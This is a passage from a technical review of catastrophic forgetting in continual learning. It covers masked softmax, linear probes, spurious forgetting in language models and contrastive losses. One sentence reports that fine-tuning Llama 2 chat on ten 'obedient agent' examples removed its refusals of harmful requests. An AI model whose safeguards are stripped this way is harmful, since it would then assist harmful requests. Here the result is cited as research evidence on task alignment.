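| MISA | 65.1% | 61.4% | 80.8% |
| MVP | 64.0% | 63.0% | 63.2% |
| FlyPrompt | 83.6% | 82.9% | 86.8% |

Four of the six methods scored 19 to 26 points higher when the softmax included only the classes in the batch than when it included all the classes seen so far. CODA-Prompt also improved on two harder image datasets, from 29.4 to 48.1 per cent and from 47.7 to 62.9 per cent. So competition from absent classes still lowers performance substantially when the main body of the network is frozen.

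The two exceptions handle their output layers differently. FlyPrompt predicts with running averages of earlier output weights, which may already undo much of the damage. MVP has its own strategy for the output layer, which may explain why the mask made no difference to it. Yan and colleagues do not test either explanation.

They also tried a partial mask that randomly left each previously seen class out of the loss half of the time. With this mask, CODA-Prompt scored 57.1 per cent, almost the same as with no mask. A likely reason is that the loss keeps lowering an absent class's probability until it is close to zero, and this can still happen when the class is included only half of the time.

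Masking is now routine in training with frozen bodies. *Universal Incremental Learning* (2025) applies a mask over the current task's classes to every method it compares, and *From Offline to Online Memory-Free and Task-Free Continual Learning via Fine-Grained Hypergradients* (2025) adds a batch-wise mask to existing prompt methods. This makes published baselines hard to compare unless the papers state which classes entered the loss. In Yan and colleagues' test, changing only those classes raised L2P from 53.4 to 79.1 per cent, a larger gap than the one between L2P and the best method under the same mask.

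## Whether old knowledge is erased or only unreadable

If later training changes only the output layer, the representations of old pictures don't change, so every new mistake on them comes from the output layer. When the whole network trains, the cause is harder to find. The earlier layers may no longer compute the features that distinguished cats from dogs, and the network then has to learn them again. But if they still compute those features in a form the old output layer can't use, a new output layer is enough to fix the mistakes.

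### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe helps to show whether old knowledge is erased or only unreadable. If a probe trained on the old task's data classifies the old test images well, the network's representation still separates their classes.

Suppose a network's body turns each picture into two numbers, (3, 1) for a cat and (1, 3) for a dog. The output layer uses the first number as the logit for cat and the second as the logit for dog. If later training swaps the two numbers, the old output layer mislabels every picture, and accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero. The representation still contains as much information as before, and swapping the output layer's two weight vectors restores full accuracy.

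The same is true if training multiplies every representation $h$ by an invertible matrix $M$. The original output weights $W$ gave the logits $Wh$, and the weights $WM^{-1}$ give the same logits from $Mh$. A change that has no inverse erases information. If training replaced both numbers with their sum, cats and dogs would have the same representation, (4, 4), and no output layer could tell them apart.

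In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022), Davari, Asadi and colleagues used the example of permuted features to criticise the standard measures of forgetting. They defined representation forgetting as the fall in probe accuracy on a task after the network trains on later ones. In one test, a network learned five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then the other five. The network's own accuracy on the first five fell from about 85 to 63.6 per cent, while probe accuracy fell only from 85.8 to 80.1 per cent.

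They also trained probes on the outputs of earlier parts of the network. In the first five of its six blocks of layers, probe accuracy changed by little more than one point in either direction. Ramasesh and colleagues had previously measured the similarity between each block's representations before and after the second task, on a scale where 1 means the same. It was only 0.31 in the fifth block, where the probe lost about one point, so a representation can change a great deal without becoming much less useful.

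The gap between the two measures was larger over a longer sequence. The table shows accuracy on the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks in the task-incremental setting.

| Training | Just after task 1 | After all ten tasks | Linear probe after all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| Distillation | 82.1% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 82.4% | 61.3% | 76.0% |

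Replay beat plain fine-tuning by 40 points in ordinary accuracy but by only 11 in probe accuracy. Making the plainly fine-tuned network four times as wide raised its final accuracy on the first task by less than half a point, but raised probe accuracy by nearly six. Measuring only the network's own answers would therefore miss most of the effect of width.

Davari and colleagues concluded that in many standard tests, plain fine-tuning does little harm to the representation. Another of their results shows why probe accuracy is hard to interpret as memory. A network trained on each image only once scored 18.6 per cent on the first task just after learning it, but a probe scored 39.8 per cent on that task nine tasks later. The probe was itself trained on the first task's images, and the network's body had since been trained on nine other tasks. Much of the probe's score may therefore not come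 from what the network retained from the first task.

### How much of the gain survives

Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, based their reply on this problem. They trained a network on 19 tasks in turn, each with five classes of photographs, in the task-incremental setting. Before training on a task, the network's output layer scores about 20 per cent, which is chance. A probe scores much higher because features from earlier tasks already help to separate the new classes. The probe's accuracy therefore rises less during training on the task and has less room to fall afterwards.

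Their measure, relative forgetting, divides the later loss by the original gain. If $a_{k,j}$ is accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $k$, relative forgetting after $n$ further tasks is

$$\mathrm{rF}_{n,j} = \frac{a_{j,j} - a_{j+n,j}}{a_{j,j} - a_{j-1,j}}$$

The accuracies can come from the network's own output layer or from a probe. A made-up example shows how far the absolute and relative measures can differ:

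| | Before the task | Just after it | Later | Points lost | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 20% | 85% | 23% | 62 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 70% | 86% | 71% | 15 | 0.94 |

The output layer has lost four times as many points as the probe, but both have lost nearly everything that training on the task had added. Hess and colleagues found this pattern in their real network for all but the first few tasks. The representation kept more of its gain from the early tasks, especially the first.

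To find out whether this was memory, they trained a control network on the same sequence with one task left out. The control cannot remember the omitted task, but it can learn features from the other tasks that are useful for it. If the full network has higher probe accuracy on the omitted task than the control, the difference must come from that task's data.

Hess and colleagues repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. Just after training on a task, the full network outscored its control by 12 to 23 points. By the end of the sequence, the lead had shrunk to between 0.1 and 2.3 points, and the margins of error were too wide to show whether any of it was real. Even for the first task, which seemed well retained, the lead fell from 23.4 points to 0.1, so the network could have learned the remaining useful features from later tasks.

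Probe accuracy measures how useful the representation still is for an old task, and Davari and colleagues were right about that. Relative forgetting measures how much of the improvement from learning the task has survived. The control tests whether the surviving improvement depended on that task at all, and its results contradict the view that plain fine-tuning preserves task-specific knowledge.

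Relative forgetting is an unreliable measure for networks that start with very good features, because if training on a task adds only one point, losing that point counts as total forgetting. A linear probe also cannot detect information that only a non-linear classifier can extract.

Losing these features also makes the representation less useful for new problems. Hess and colleagues tested saved copies of the network on a twentieth task that no copy had trained on. Probe accuracy was 24.9 points higher with the final network alone than with an untrained network, and 36.5 points higher with all the copies together. The copies kept most of their advantage when the researchers compressed the joint representation to the size of a single copy's.

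### Old classes that look like unseen ones

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call forgetting shallow if a probe can recover the lost accuracy and deep if it cannot. They found that replaying a small store of old images was enough to prevent deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting disappeared only when the network replayed nearly all the old data.

One explanation for the difference is that, after long training, the representations of the few stored images bunch tightly around their class averages. Many different boundaries then separate the stored images perfectly, but most of them cut through the wider spread of old images that the network no longer sees. The loss is near zero for all these boundaries, so minimizing it does not steer training toward one that also separates the unseen images.

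Their account of training without replay is consistent with the control experiment. The output layer distinguishes the current classes along a limited set of directions in the representation. Soon after a new task began, the average representations of the old classes differed as little along those directions as those of classes the network had never seen. Any remaining differences between the old classes lay in other directions, where the gradient from the current task no longer acted.

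In the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues, which applies once the representations have settled, weight decay gradually shrinks what is left of an old class's average representation. Each step multiplies this remainder by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0005$, it halves about every 14,000 steps. Weight decay also protects the old representations, because it limits the growth of the current classes' averages, which would otherwise add noise.

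The two studies seem to disagree about pretrained networks. Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no deep forgetting in them, even with very little replay. Hess and colleagues trained a network pretrained on ImageNet, without replay, on tasks drawn from nearly the same images, and found that its representation quickly got worse. Replay may explain the difference. The choice of measure may also matter, because a good pretrained network gains few points from each task and so has few to lose.

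### Features that turn, fade and overlap

A probe gives a single score for a whole representation, so it cannot show what has happened to the parts. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues describe forgetting one feature at a time. By a feature they mean a pattern in the input, such as fur or a curved edge, that the network encodes as a direction in a layer's activations. The activation vector for an input $x$ is then

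$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ measures how strongly feature $i$ is present and the vector $\phi_i$ is its direction and strength in that layer. Later layers recover the feature with a readout, a list of weights $r_i$ chosen so that $r_i\cdot a(x)$ is close to $f_i(x)$.

Training on new data can rotate a feature vector or change its length. Suppose the vector for "fur" and its readout are both (1, 0), and training rotates the vector to (0, 1), a direction no other feature uses. The old readout now gives zero for every furry animal, but a readout of (0, 1) recovers the feature perfectly. If the vector instead shrinks to half its length and no other feature overlaps with it, doubling the readout compensates.

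The damage is more serious when features crowd one another. Masip and colleagues measure this with allocated capacity, a quantity from earlier work on how networks store features:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

Two features of length 1 at right angles each have a capacity of 1. If one rotates until the angle between them is 60 degrees, their dot product is 0.5 and both capacities fall to 0.8. If the rotated feature also shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5 and the other feature's rises to 0.94.

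| What happens to the feature | Can a new readout recover it? |
|---|---|
| It rotates into an unused direction | Yes |
| It grows or shrinks without overlapping others | Yes, unless it vanishes |
| It rotates towards other features | Only partly in a crowded layer |
| It fades while overlapping others | Less and less as it weakens |
| It vanishes | No |

Masip and colleagues treat any overlap between features as a loss of readability, which is slightly too strict. If a two-dimensional layer holds only two features, a suitable readout can still separate them exactly as long as they point along different lines. Some loss becomes unavoidable when a layer holds more active features than dimensions, which the researchers believe is normal in real networks.

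In a test of these ideas, a small linear model squeezed 80 features into 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in turn. On a scale where 1 is complete forgetting, the model scored 0.26 with the old readouts and 0.12 with newly trained ones when tasks overlapped moderately, so new readouts could undo about half of the damage. When the tasks shared all their features and used them in the same way, the scores were 0.21 with the old readouts and almost zero with new ones. In that case the features had grown stronger with further training, and the old readouts were inaccurate because they were fitted to the earlier strengths.

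When the tasks shared all their features but used them in opposite ways, the fresh probe still showed forgetting of 0.16, even though the features had become stronger. Training had rearranged the features to suit the new task, and those that had cancelled each other's interference no longer did, which made them harder to recover.

In a real network, nobody knows the features in advance. Masip and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on the five tasks of Split CIFAR-10 and saved a copy after each. They used a crosscoder, a second network that learns one list of features for all the copies and a separate direction for each feature in each copy. This let them follow a feature from one task to the next.

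In the task-incremental setting, important features mainly faded after their task ended, and their overlap changed little. The training used no weight decay, so the fading must have come from the gradients of the new tasks. Masip and colleagues also built new readouts by hand from the changed feature directions. These readouts restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but barely helped with the other tasks. In the class-incremental setting, the features faded less and overlapped more.

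The failure of the rebuilt readouts suggests that the information was gone, but doesn't prove it. They used only the five most important features of each task, and a probe trained on old data might have found more. A crosscoder's features are also approximations that can change from one training run to the next, and Masip and colleagues describe the case study as preliminary.

### Facts that other data cannot teach

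Image tasks overlap, so a network can relearn an edge detector from almost any photographs. But nothing else in the data reveals an invented person's birthday, so if a language model can still produce it after further training, the model must have kept it.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six facts such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They then taught it to answer questions about these people, and after that about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100 per cent to around 10 per cent.

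To check whether the facts were gone, the researchers briefly retrained copies of the model saved throughout the last stage, using questions about half of the original people. They then tested each copy on the other half, whose facts the retraining could not supply. Accuracy on that half was close to 100 per cent for copies saved during the first 150 steps of the stage and still 96 per cent for the copy saved at the end. This is a stricter test than the relearning experiments of 1989, in which the network practised the same sums it was tested on.

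Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their terms, performance depends on underlying knowledge and on task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. They think the model had lost mainly its alignment. They saw something similar in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Fine-tuning it on ten examples that cast it as an obedient agent cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero, and fine-tuning on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99 per cent.

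The knowledge that survived in the biography experiment came from long pretraining. The question-answering stage had taught the model how to answer but no new facts about the original people. The result therefore doesn't show that facts learned in a short fine-tuning run would survive equally well.

Keeping the knowledge accessible during training was harder than recovering it later. Final accuracy on questions about the original people was 11 per cent after plain fine-tuning, 44 per cent when Zheng and colleagues froze the lowest layers and stopped early, and 77 per cent when they replayed a fifth of the old questions. All three models answered more than 99 per cent of the new questions correctly.

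### Collapse, recovery and erosion

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found a case in which old facts came back without replay. They trained a small transformer on two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each question, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves and used one half for the people in A and the other for the people in B. If Boston was in A's half of the cities, nobody in B came from Boston.

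They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half, so A's answers were equivalent to absent classes. Recall of A's facts fell to 12 per cent within about 50 steps, before the model had learned even half of the new facts. It partly recovered as the model learned the rest, then slowly declined again. Palit and colleagues call these phases collapse, recovery and erosion. In a second transformer, which included the feedforward layers that most language models have, recall of A fell to 53 per cent, recovered to 93 per cent and then declined to 75 per cent.

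Recall of B's facts barely fell during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both A's and B's facts declined slowly. So the collapse depended on which answers were missing from the new data.

The facts of A had not disappeared. At the lowest point in the first transformer, the model still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for 86 per cent of A's facts. Suppose the model answers an old question with logits of 5 for Boston (the correct answer), 3 for Chicago (also in A's half) and 1 for Denver (in B's half). Adding 6 to the logit of every answer in B's half makes Denver win with 7, but Boston still beats Chicago. Subtracting the 6 puts Boston first again, much as a single offset corrected recency bias in the image classifiers of Deng and colleagues.

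### Why the old facts move together

Palit and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a model with just two weight matrices. Each fact has a key, a vector that stands for the question:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

All the keys share the component $\mu$ because similar questions, such as those about home towns, use similar wording. The vector $e_i$ is specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step rescales that state to a fixed length, and the second matrix, the output layer, produces the logits. The loss is softmax cross-entropy.

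As in the kernel formula for a single gradient step, each new fact changes an old hidden state in proportion to the overlap between their keys. The specific parts of the keys are nearly at right angles to one another, so every old key overlaps with every new one by about $\alpha$. All the old hidden states therefore move in nearly the same way:

$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

Here $\dot h_a$ is the rate of change of an old fact's hidden state, and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states of the new facts.

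At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves of the answers, but all the correct answers are in B's half. The gradients for different people raise different answers, and these differences largely cancel in the average. All the gradients move probability from A's half to B's, so that part remains. Softmax cross-entropy thus lowers the scores of absent answers here too, but mostly by shifting the hidden states. The output weights for A's answers changed by only about 10 per cent during fine-tuning, compared with more than 60 per cent for B's. As with absent image classes, the gradient on the weights for A's answers shrank once the model gave those answers almost no probability.

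### Why the shift reverses

Recovery depends on the normalisation step. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift and $\sigma$ the length of the part of the hidden state specific to one fact. Normalisation holds the total length constant, so the specific part shrinks as the shift grows. If $\sigma = 1$ and the shift is at right angles to the specific part, increasing $s$ from 0 to 3 reduces the specific part from the whole of the normalised length to $1/\sqrt{10}$ of it, or about 32 per cent.

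Palit and colleagues derive an approximate equation for the speed at which the shift grows:

$$\dot s = \alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}} - s\,\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The quantity $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{sh}}$ measures how far the shared direction favours the correct answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions. It is positive at first and falls close to zero once the predictions have moved to B's half, because the shared direction cannot pick out one answer within that half. The quantity $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ measures the same thing for the specific parts of the new facts' hidden states.

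Early in fine-tuning, those specific parts strongly favour wrong answers, so $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ is negative. Making them smaller reduces the loss, and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ is positive and a large shift obscures correct answers. Gradient descent then reduces the shift, and because the old hidden states move along with the new ones, the old facts become readable again. Without normalisation, the term with $\bar\gamma_{\mathrm{ind}}$ is absent, so nothing reduces the shift and the collapse is permanent.

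The transformer's behaviour fits this account. When Palit and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size, recall reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, but in every run the model had learned 36 to 44 per cent of the new facts by then. Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper, which the equation does not explain.

The shift never reverses completely, because the gradient that reverses it shrinks as the errors on the new facts disappear. The output layer also keeps some of its own bias towards the new answers. Freezing that layer during fine-tuning raised the recovered accuracy in the two-matrix model from 56 to 61 per cent.

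Erosion has a separate cause. Learning a new fact also slightly changes the stored old facts that have similar keys. These changes differ from fact to fact, and nothing in the equations reverses them, so they build up for as long as the new facts produce errors. When the two-matrix model got one of A's facts wrong, it gave the most similar new fact's answer twice as often as a random new fact's.

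### Removing the shift

If the common shift hides the old facts, removing it should bring them back. In the two-matrix model, Palit and colleagues deleted the part of the weight change that acts on the shared component $\mu$. When recall of A was at its lowest, this edit raised it from 17 to 100 per cent. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised it from 55 to 91 per cent, and erosion accounted for the missing nine points. In the transformer with feedforward layers, subtracting the average change in the logits of A's facts raised recall at its lowest point from 53 to 99 per cent.

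Palit and colleagues then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on new facts whose answers did not appear among the old facts they were tracking. Some runs used invented people with random employers, cities and languages, and others used real products and their manufacturers. For each weight matrix inside the transformer's layers, they calculated the total change since fine-tuning began and removed its top singular direction, the pattern that accounts for the largest part of it. Before fine-tuning, the model had recalled 87 per cent of the old facts.

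| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | After removing one direction | Share of the loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 83% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 65% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | all |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 75% |

Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. However, the edit reduced recall of the new facts, because they used the removed direction too. At step 400, recall fell from 90 to 40 per cent for the invented people and from 100 to 66 per cent for the products.

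Despite this drawback, the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training, since no such point matched the edited model's recall of both old and new facts. Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models that recalled equal shares of the new facts. In the product run, when both models recalled 34 per cent of the new facts, the edited one recalled 88 per cent of the old facts and the unedited one 73 per cent. When both recalled 66 per cent of the new facts, the figures for old facts were 79 and 72 per cent.

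Training alone brought back some of the old facts in the runs with invented people but not in those with products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's name gives a clue to its maker, as a car's name suggests a car company, so the shared direction remains useful and training never removes it. The names of invented people give no clue to the random facts about them. This explanation is less well supported than the shift itself, because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model.

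It is also unclear how far the shift explains the earlier result by Zheng and colleagues. Palit and colleagues had to build the split between answers into their biography data, because such data normally lack one. They say only that the shift may be one form of lost task alignment.

### What lasts

Most of the knowledge these language models suddenly lost was still stored but inaccessible. Retraining on facts about other people recovered about 95 per cent of what Zheng and colleagues' model had lost, and removing one direction from each matrix restored at least 65 per cent of what OLMo 2 1B had lost. These are minimum estimates of what the models still stored, because a better recovery method might have found more.

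In the CIFAR-100 image experiment of Davari and colleagues, a probe regained 44 of the 61 points lost on the first task, or 72 per cent. But most of what a probe finds may be general features that any similar task would have taught. In the control experiments of Hess and colleagues, almost no task-specific features were left by the end, so for small networks trained from scratch without replay, the loss of these features is lasting.

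The lasting part of the forgetting also grows with further training. In the two-matrix model, Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from every update during training. This completely prevented the collapse in access to A's facts but did not slow their erosion. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45 per cent of them, compared with 51 per cent after ordinary training.

Softmax cross-entropy pushes down the scores of answers absent from the new training data. This helps explain the collapse, which did not occur when the new answers came from both halves. It cannot be the whole cause of the erosion, because facts faded slowly even when their answers were still in use. Palit and colleagues did not try other losses, so their experiments do not show whether a different loss would have avoided the collapse or slowed the erosion.

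## Contrastive and squared-error losses compared with cross-entropy

Some practitioners make a stronger claim against cross-entropy, that it is the root cause of catastrophic forgetting and that a supervised contrastive loss cures it. Hoang (2026) coaches job candidates to give this answer in *Machine Learning System Design Interview #49*. Hoang argues that cross-entropy maps inputs to "rigid, mutually exclusive logits", so the network must overwrite old weights whenever a new class arrives, much as zookeepers with concrete pens must rebuild the zoo for each new animal. On this view, weight penalties, lower learning rates and frozen layers treat only the symptom. The zoo analogy does not test the claim. A test would need two networks that differ in their loss and in as little else as possible, and few published comparisons come close to that.

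### A softmax over pictures

The supervised contrastive loss, from *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020), does not use an output layer. A small extra network, the projection, turns each picture's representation into a vector $z$ of length 1, and the loss compares the pictures in a batch with one another:

$$L = \sum_i \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{j\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{z_i\cdot z_k/\tau}}$$

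Here $P(i)$ is the set of other pictures in the batch in the same class as picture $i$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose a batch contains two foxes, at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and two wolves, at $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, with $\tau = 0.5$. The first fox has a dot product of 0.8 with the other fox, 0 with the first wolf and 0.6 with the second. Dividing by $\tau$ and taking exponentials gives 4.95, 1.00 and 3.32. The other fox's share of the total is 0.53, and $-\log 0.53$ is 0.63.

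| Picture | Share of the other fox | Share of the first wolf | Share of the second wolf | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fox | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Second fox | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 1.11 |

The second fox has the larger loss because it lies closer to a wolf than to the other fox. The wolves mirror the foxes, so the four losses add up to 3.48. If training moved both foxes to $(1, 0)$ and both wolves to $(-1, 0)$, the loss would fall to about 0.04 per picture.

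Each share in the table is a softmax probability, and the loss is its negative logarithm, as in cross-entropy. So the competition Hoang objects to remains, but it is with other pictures instead of class weight vectors.

This gives a reason to expect less damage to old classes. If the network learned cats and dogs earlier, neither class enters the calculation when it trains on foxes, and there is no cat weight vector or bias for a fox picture to push down. But masked cross-entropy also leaves absent classes alone, so a contrastive loss that beats the full softmax may do so because it excludes those classes, not because of its form. The replay experiments of Caccia and colleagues support this explanation, since their contrastive loss did about as badly as cross-entropy when old classes served as negatives.

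However, the contrastive loss does not protect the body of the network, and nothing in it keeps fox embeddings out of the region that cat embeddings already occupy.

A network without an output layer can't classify inputs until someone adds a classifier and fits it to labelled examples of every class, including the old ones. Fitting the classifier at this stage lets it adjust to any changes in the representation. The original output layer of a cross-entropy network is not refitted in this way, so comparing the two networks is fair only if both are given a new classifier.

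### Plain fine-tuning with each loss

In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues compared the losses using linear probes, training a new classifier on the features learned with each loss. They fine-tuned with the contrastive loss alone, without replay or distillation. In one experiment, they trained a network on ImageNet and then on three smaller image datasets of indoor scenes, birds and flowers. The network kept more of its ImageNet probe accuracy with the contrastive loss than with distillation, a method designed to prevent forgetting, and about as much as with a weak elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty.

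However, the contrastive network learned two of the three new collections less well than the cross-entropy network did. The table gives accuracy on each collection while it was the current task.

| Training | Scenes | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 56.9% | 54.5% | 89.3% |
| Contrastive | 57.1% | 50.4% | 85.3% |
| Distillation | 57.6% | 43.1% | 85.3% |
| Weak EWC penalty | 52.5% | 47.8% | 85.9% |
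| Strong EWC penalty | 42.1% | 38.3% | 79.1% |

Part of the contrastive network's advantage over plain cross-entropy may come from having learned less, since a network that changes less while learning birds and flowers has less opportunity to forget ImageNet. The strong EWC penalty, for example, gave the worst results on the new collections and the best on ImageNet. But weaker learning can't fully explain the contrastive result, because distillation did worse than the contrastive loss on birds, no better on flowers, and still retained less of ImageNet.

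The contrastive loss did particularly well over long sequences. On the first of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, its probe accuracy dropped at first, then levelled off, rose, and eventually passed distillation's. Davari and colleagues also split a low-resolution version of ImageNet into 200 tasks of five classes each. By the later tasks, contrastive fine-tuning had overtaken replay with five stored images per class, while cross-entropy fine-tuning had only caught up with distillation. Davari and colleagues report the same pattern for other tasks in the sequence.

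The curves must rise partly because the network learns useful features from later tasks, so they are better evidence that contrastive training builds up general features than that it preserves old ones.

These experiments also rule out the simplest explanation for the advantage, which is that the alternative losses leave the output weights of earlier classes unchanged. The experiments are task-incremental, and in that setting cross-entropy normally leaves those weights unchanged too.

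Averaged over the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, the contrastive network scored 53.9 per cent and the cross-entropy network 35.5, but this gap overstates the benefit of the contrastive loss because the networks also used different classifiers. The contrastive network classified each picture by comparing it with the average representation of each class, which Davari and colleagues calculated at the end from five stored images per class. The cross-entropy network used output weights left over from each task. With new linear probes trained on all the old data, the same cross-entropy network averaged 70.8 per cent. The comparison doesn't include a cross-entropy network that used the same five images per class, so it can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the classifier.

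### Co2L taken apart

In *Co2L*, Cha, Lee and Shin (2021) make a milder claim than Hoang's. They argue that networks forget features that later tasks don't need, and that contrastive training produces features that are useful for more tasks. A network that only has to tell apples from bananas can rely on colour. If the next task is to tell apples from strawberries, colour no longer helps and the network may forget it, whereas features for shape and texture would have stayed useful.

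Cha and colleagues compared two networks on the five two-class tasks of Split CIFAR-10, without replay or distillation. They trained one with the contrastive loss, and trained the body and output layer of the other together in the usual way. After each task, they trained a linear probe on all the data seen so far. Average accuracy on earlier tasks was 66.46 per cent for the contrastive network and 21.79 per cent for the other.

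This 45-point gap is the most dramatic result in favour of contrastive training, but better memory explains only some of it. When the probe was trained on all ten classes, the contrastive network also led by 30 points, 62.76 to 32.77, on tasks that neither network had been trained on yet. Forgetting cannot explain a lead on those tasks, so much of the advantage must come from better general features. The conventional network's score is also surprisingly low. In the two-task CIFAR-10 experiment of Davari and colleagues, a probe on a cross-entropy network still scored 80 per cent on the first task, although it had only five classes to choose from.

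The full Co2L method adds two protections, replay and a form of distillation. Replay uses stored images only as negatives. Distillation converts each image's similarities to the other images in the batch into probabilities, and penalises the network if these differ from the probabilities its earlier version gives. The table shows what each part contributed on Split CIFAR-10 in the class-incremental setting.

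| Training of the representation | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 53.25% |
| With replay | 53.57% |
| With distillation | 58.89% |
| With replay and distillation | 65.57% |

Replay alone added almost nothing and distillation alone added 5.6 points, but together they added 12.3. All four networks used 200 stored images to train the final classifier, so even the result in the first row relies on old data.

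Cha and colleagues quote 44.79 per cent for ordinary replay with 200 images, so the contrastive loss alone did better. But they trained their classifier after the representation was finished and showed it every class equally often, which should remove much of the recency bias. They also quote 64.88 per cent for DER++, which combines cross-entropy with stored logits. That is within the margin of error of the full Co2L, so a cross-entropy method with the right protection against forgetting can do about as well.

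When the contrastive loss also pulled stored images of the same class together, accuracy fell from 65.57 to 60.49 per cent. The images' representations bunched tightly and no longer covered the wider spread of their class. Lanzillotta and colleagues later described similar bunching in ordinary replay.

Co2L does not come close to solving forgetting on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes split into ten tasks, it scored 13.88 per cent with 200 stored images and 20.12 per cent with 500. A more recent paper, *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), includes a contrastive term in its method but attributes most of the improvement to the method's memory of old classes, and describes the contrastive term as "a complementary stabilizer".

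### A contrastive network that forgets

Hess and colleagues reached a different conclusion in their 2023 study of feature forgetting. They repeated their main experiments with the supervised contrastive loss, on the same 20 tasks from MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Probe accuracy on each task peaked just after the network learned it and then decayed, almost as it did with cross-entropy. Measured by relative forgetting, the contrastive network quickly lost what it had gained from each task. It was also less accurate than the cross-entropy network.

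Comparisons with control networks that skipped one task led to the same conclusion. Training on any single task improved the contrastive representation only slightly more than training on the other tasks alone, and this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of the sequence. Hess and colleagues also tried Barlow Twins, a loss for training networks on altered copies of images without class labels. The resulting features were more useful for other tasks, but these networks also forgot what they had gained.

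Davari and colleagues also split MiniImageNet into 20 tasks, so the images do not explain the disagreement. Some of it is due to the choice of measure, because probe accuracy alone may not reveal the loss of features specific to one task. But no choice of measure explains why the contrastive network learned less well than the cross-entropy network in one study and retained so much in the other.

Hess and colleagues trained the cross-entropy network for 50 passes through each task's data. They trained the contrastive network for 500 passes through the first task and 100 through each later one, following schedules from earlier work, and used a different optimiser and learning rate. Longer training can change the body more and increase forgetting, so the contrastive network might have forgotten less on a shorter schedule. The study shows that a contrastive loss does not reliably prevent forgetting,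 but it does not isolate the effect of the loss.

### Other losses based on similarity

The supervised contrastive loss belongs to a larger family. The triplet loss, one of its special cases, compares an anchor picture $a$ with a picture $p$ of the same class and a picture $n$ of another class:

$$L = \max\bigl(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m,\; 0\bigr)$$

where $d$ is the distance between two representations and $m$ is a margin. If a fox lies 0.5 from another fox and 0.9 from a wolf, and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.6. It reaches zero once the wolf is at least 1 further away than the other fox. Many triplets already satisfy the margin and teach the network nothing, so training depends on picking informative ones, a step known as mining.

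Huo and van Zyl (2021), in *Incremental Class Learning using Variational Autoencoders with Similarity Learning*, compared the triplet loss with a loss on pairs of pictures, a loss on the angles within triplets, and the center loss, which adds a pull towards each class's average to softmax cross-entropy. Each network learned half of the classes in a dataset and then the rest one at a time. Each new class was trained alongside one old class, since these losses need at least two classes to compare. To measure forgetting, they used each test picture as a search query and checked how many of the most similar pictures belonged to the same class.

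In earlier work, the triplet loss seemed the most resistant to forgetting, but that work used no special mining (selection of training examples) for the pair and angular losses. With suitable mining for each, the networks forgot at "approximately the same rate", though the angular loss did slightly better and the center loss clearly worse. The triplet loss's apparent advantage therefore came largely from the selection of training examples. On a dataset of handwritten letters, networks with no protection against forgetting eventually forgot the first letters completely.

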